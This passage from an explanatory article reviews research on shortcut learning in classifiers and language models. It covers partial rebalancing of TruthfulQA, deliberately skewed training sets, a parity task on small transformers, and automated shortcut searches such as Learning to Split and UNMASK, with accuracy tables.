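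Schwartz and Stanovsky add that some correlations are useful defaults. A person asked who the US president is will assume the question is about today, even though the answer would be different for 2019. Balancing away such defaults would make a model less useful when context is missing. They make an exception for social biases, such as the association between gender and occupation, where they don't want a model to have a default. For other cases, they suggest training on more varied contexts and letting models decline to answer when the text is ambiguous.

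### Partial balancing of TruthfulQA

Balancing a dataset's labels can leave other shortcuts in place. TruthfulQA, a widely used benchmark, asks language models to choose between a true and a false answer to each question, so its labels are balanced by design. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, including length and the number of negations. Without seeing the questions, the classifier distinguished true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy.

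The team then repeatedly removed the pair of answers that most reinforced these patterns. Once the classifier was close to chance, they put back any pairs that didn't raise its score above a set limit. This left 476 of the 790 pairs, on which the classifier's accuracy was 52.2%.

To see whether this changed what models learn, Namjoo and colleagues trained nine classifiers, each based on a different language model, once on the full dataset and once on the reduced one. They tested them on 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the surface features typical of true ones. Training on the reduced dataset raised accuracy for eight of the nine, and five of those gains were statistically significant. The Phi-3.5-mini classifier improved from 43.5% to 58.0%. Random subsets of 476 pairs did not produce similar gains overall, so the smaller size doesn't explain them.

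On 131 pairs written without regard to these features, none of the nine classifiers' scores changed significantly, although a test that small could miss a loss of a few points. Two classifiers still scored below 50% on the reversed pairs, so they were probably using some of the misleading features. Namjoo and colleagues also warn that the reduced dataset may contain cues outside their six features, or cues that appear only when the question and answer are read together.

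### Strengthening the bias in training

Reif and Schwartz (2023) argue in *Fighting Bias with Bias* that balancing the training data can make the remaining shortcuts harder to study. They recommend making the training data more biased and then testing only on examples that go against the bias. Their method uses skewed training data, as the basic shortcut-test split does, but it removes all counterexamples from training and doesn't require naming the spurious attribute.

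They tried three ways of finding counterexamples:

- Choose the examples to which a model gives the lowest probability of the right label, averaged over training.
- Do the same with a model that sees only part of the input, such as the second sentence of a pair, and so has to rely on superficial cues.
- Group similar examples using a trained model's internal representation, and choose those whose label is unusual for their cluster.

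The table shows RoBERTa-large's accuracy with the clustering method. QQP is a set of question pairs labelled by whether the two questions mean the same thing. The ordinary-test figures in the last row are averages over all three methods.

| Training data | MultiNLI, ordinary test | MultiNLI, counterexamples | QQP, ordinary test | QQP, counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90.4% | 71.9% | 92.0% | 73.5% |
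| Random subset of the same size as below | 90.3% | 71.9% | 91.6% | 71.8% |
| Without counterexamples | 88.4% | 50.5% | 88.3% | 31.3% |

The random subset rules out the smaller amount of data as the cause of the drop, and all three models had the same test examples. But the counterexamples may differ from the rest in other ways. For instance, they may contain rare kinds of sentence, and a model trained without such sentences might do badly on them even if it doesn't use a shortcut.

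Putting 20% of the counterexamples back into training closed about half of the gap, but even 70% didn't close it completely. Two existing methods for reducing bias hardly helped when the training data had no identified counterexamples, raising accuracy on MultiNLI from 50.5% to at most 51.4%.

Reif and Schwartz say they don't recommend collecting biased data. The skewed training set is meant for testing models and training methods, so their advice is compatible with balancing the data for a model that people will use.

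### When more skew helped small transformers

Chou and Hoang (July 2026) reported in *When Data Imbalance Helps* that a more skewed training set could make some models more likely to learn the right rule. They trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, on lists of five whole numbers from 0 to 19. The label was whether the sum was odd or even, and the shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even.

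Each training set had 16,384 lists, and the shortcut gave the right answer for 50%, 70% or 90% of them. The main test was a fully reversed set of 2,048 lists, where the shortcut was always wrong. The model was checked every 100 epochs (passes through the training data), and a run counted as successful if the model got all 2,048 lists right in at least one check. The table shows the share of 30 runs that succeeded. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that combine information from different positions in the list.

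| Model | Shortcut right for 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

Chou and Hoang propose an explanation they call shortcut saturation. Once a model has learned the shortcut, it makes almost no errors on the 90% of lists that fit, so those lists have little further effect on training. The other 10% keep producing large errors and come to dominate the updates. A two-layer model may have enough capacity to learn the correct rule alongside the shortcut, while a one-layer model keeps relying on the shortcut. Their measurements fit this explanation, but they describe the evidence as correlational.

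The effect of skew was more consistent across tasks than the effect of model size. In a version with three labels, where the shortcut used the first number, models with two layers and two heads succeeded in 0% of runs when the shortcut was right for one in three lists, the chance rate. They succeeded in 93% of runs when it was right for 15% of the lists and in 90% when it was right for half. In another three-label version, a one-layer model did best, succeeding in 50% of runs, while no two-layer model succeeded in more than 27%. On an easier version of the original task, with numbers from 0 to 10, the models with two layers and two heads succeeded in all ten runs even with balanced data.

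Success was also often temporary. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of 30 runs on the most skewed data reached a perfect score on the reversed set, but 15 of those 21 later went back to relying mostly on the shortcut. Without a reversed set, a researcher might not know when to stop training.

The result might not apply to other tasks, because in this one learning the shortcut may be a step towards the right rule. The largest number is one of the five in the sum, so finding out whether it is odd is part of the correct calculation. In contrast, learning to recognize a lake doesn't help a classifier learn the shape of a duck's bill. Chou and Hoang also didn't test group DRO, reweighting or subsampling. Their result is a good reason not to assume that balanced training data is always best, but it doesn't justify skewing the data for a practical classifier.

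### Searching for unknown shortcuts

Some methods look for shortcuts automatically and then use what they find to define the groups.

#### Learning to Split

Bao and Barzilay (2022), in *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection*, train a program to find the split on which a classifier does worst. One network, the Splitter, assigns each labelled example to training or testing. Another, the Predictor, learns from the training part and is scored on the test part. The Splitter learns to move correctly predicted examples out of the test part. The Predictor then trains from scratch on the new split, and the process repeats until the gap between its training and test performance stops growing.

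Without restrictions, the Splitter could succeed by leaving too little training data or by putting all the examples of one label in the test part. Bao and Barzilay therefore penalise it if the training part is far from 75% of the data, or if the mix of labels differs between the two parts.

On MultiNLI, test accuracy fell from 79.4% with a random split to 27.8% with the learned one. A low score is expected because the Splitter picks test examples that the Predictor gets wrong, so the contents of the two parts are better evidence of a shortcut. In the training part, most sentence pairs with a negation word were contradictions, while in the test part most were not. The Splitter found this known shortcut without being given a list of negation words.

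Bao and Barzilay then used the two parts in place of a recorded attribute, combining them with the labels to form groups for group DRO. The table shows worst-group accuracy:

| Training | Attribute labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 64.8% | 41.1% | 60.4% |
| Group DRO with learned groups | None | 86.1% | 83.3% | 72.1% |
| Group DRO with true groups | Training and validation | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |

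The learned groups gave most of the benefit of the true groups, even though the team also chose its models without attribute labels. The Waterbirds result is probably slightly inflated, because the search also used the validation images, which have balanced backgrounds.

#### UNMASK

The groups from a learned split have no names, so someone has to work out what the examples in each group have in common. *UNMASK*, from August 2026, describes a search that produces readable rules. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short function that returns true or false for any text. The search keeps patterns that are clearly correlated with a label in one part of the data and again in another.

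It then checks whether a trained classifier uses each pattern. One language model edits the pattern out of a text while trying to preserve the correct label, and another model checks the edit. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls far enough, the pattern counts as a shortcut. In a manual check of 100 accepted edits, 94 had preserved the label.

On MultiNLI, the search found ten patterns, including shared words and negation. BERT, an older language model, used nine of them, and RoBERTa used six. One pattern raised the odds of its label about tenfold in the data, but neither model used it.

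Results on film reviews are relevant to the argument about "amazing". The search found words that were strongly correlated with positive or negative reviews, but removing them while preserving the opinion barely changed the classifier's answers. None of the 13 patterns with enough examples to test counted as a shortcut. These edits probably often replace one positive word with another, though, so the results don't show that the classifier could do without such words altogether.

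The confirmed patterns can also define groups for balancing. On CivilComments, the patterns covered all eight recorded identities except "male" and "female". Retraining BERT's last layer on groups balanced by these patterns raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. Kirichenko and colleagues reported a similar accuracy, 70.1%, with hand-labelled groups.

#### What a search can miss

Like balancing, both methods fail when the minority groups are empty, for example if every polar bear is in snow and every Samoyed (a white dog) is on grass. Learning to Split can also pick out labelling errors instead of a shortcut, since putting all the mislabelled examples in the test part lowers accuracy too. Training a model to do well on that part would then teach it the errors. Bao and Barzilay leave separating several independent biases to future work.

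*UNMASK* can find only patterns that can be written as a rule about the text, which excludes many differences in topic or style. Its search of MultiNLI used only 5,000 examples, so it could easily miss a rare cue. An edit may change more than the intended pattern. When several patterns occur in one text, the program usually removes them together, which can exaggerate the effect of each.

A search that finds no surface cue is also hard to interpret. The researchers applied the first stages of the search to a benchmark of preferred and rejected chatbot answers. In the part about following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical tests. That part may have had no surface cue, or it may have had one that the rules could not express.
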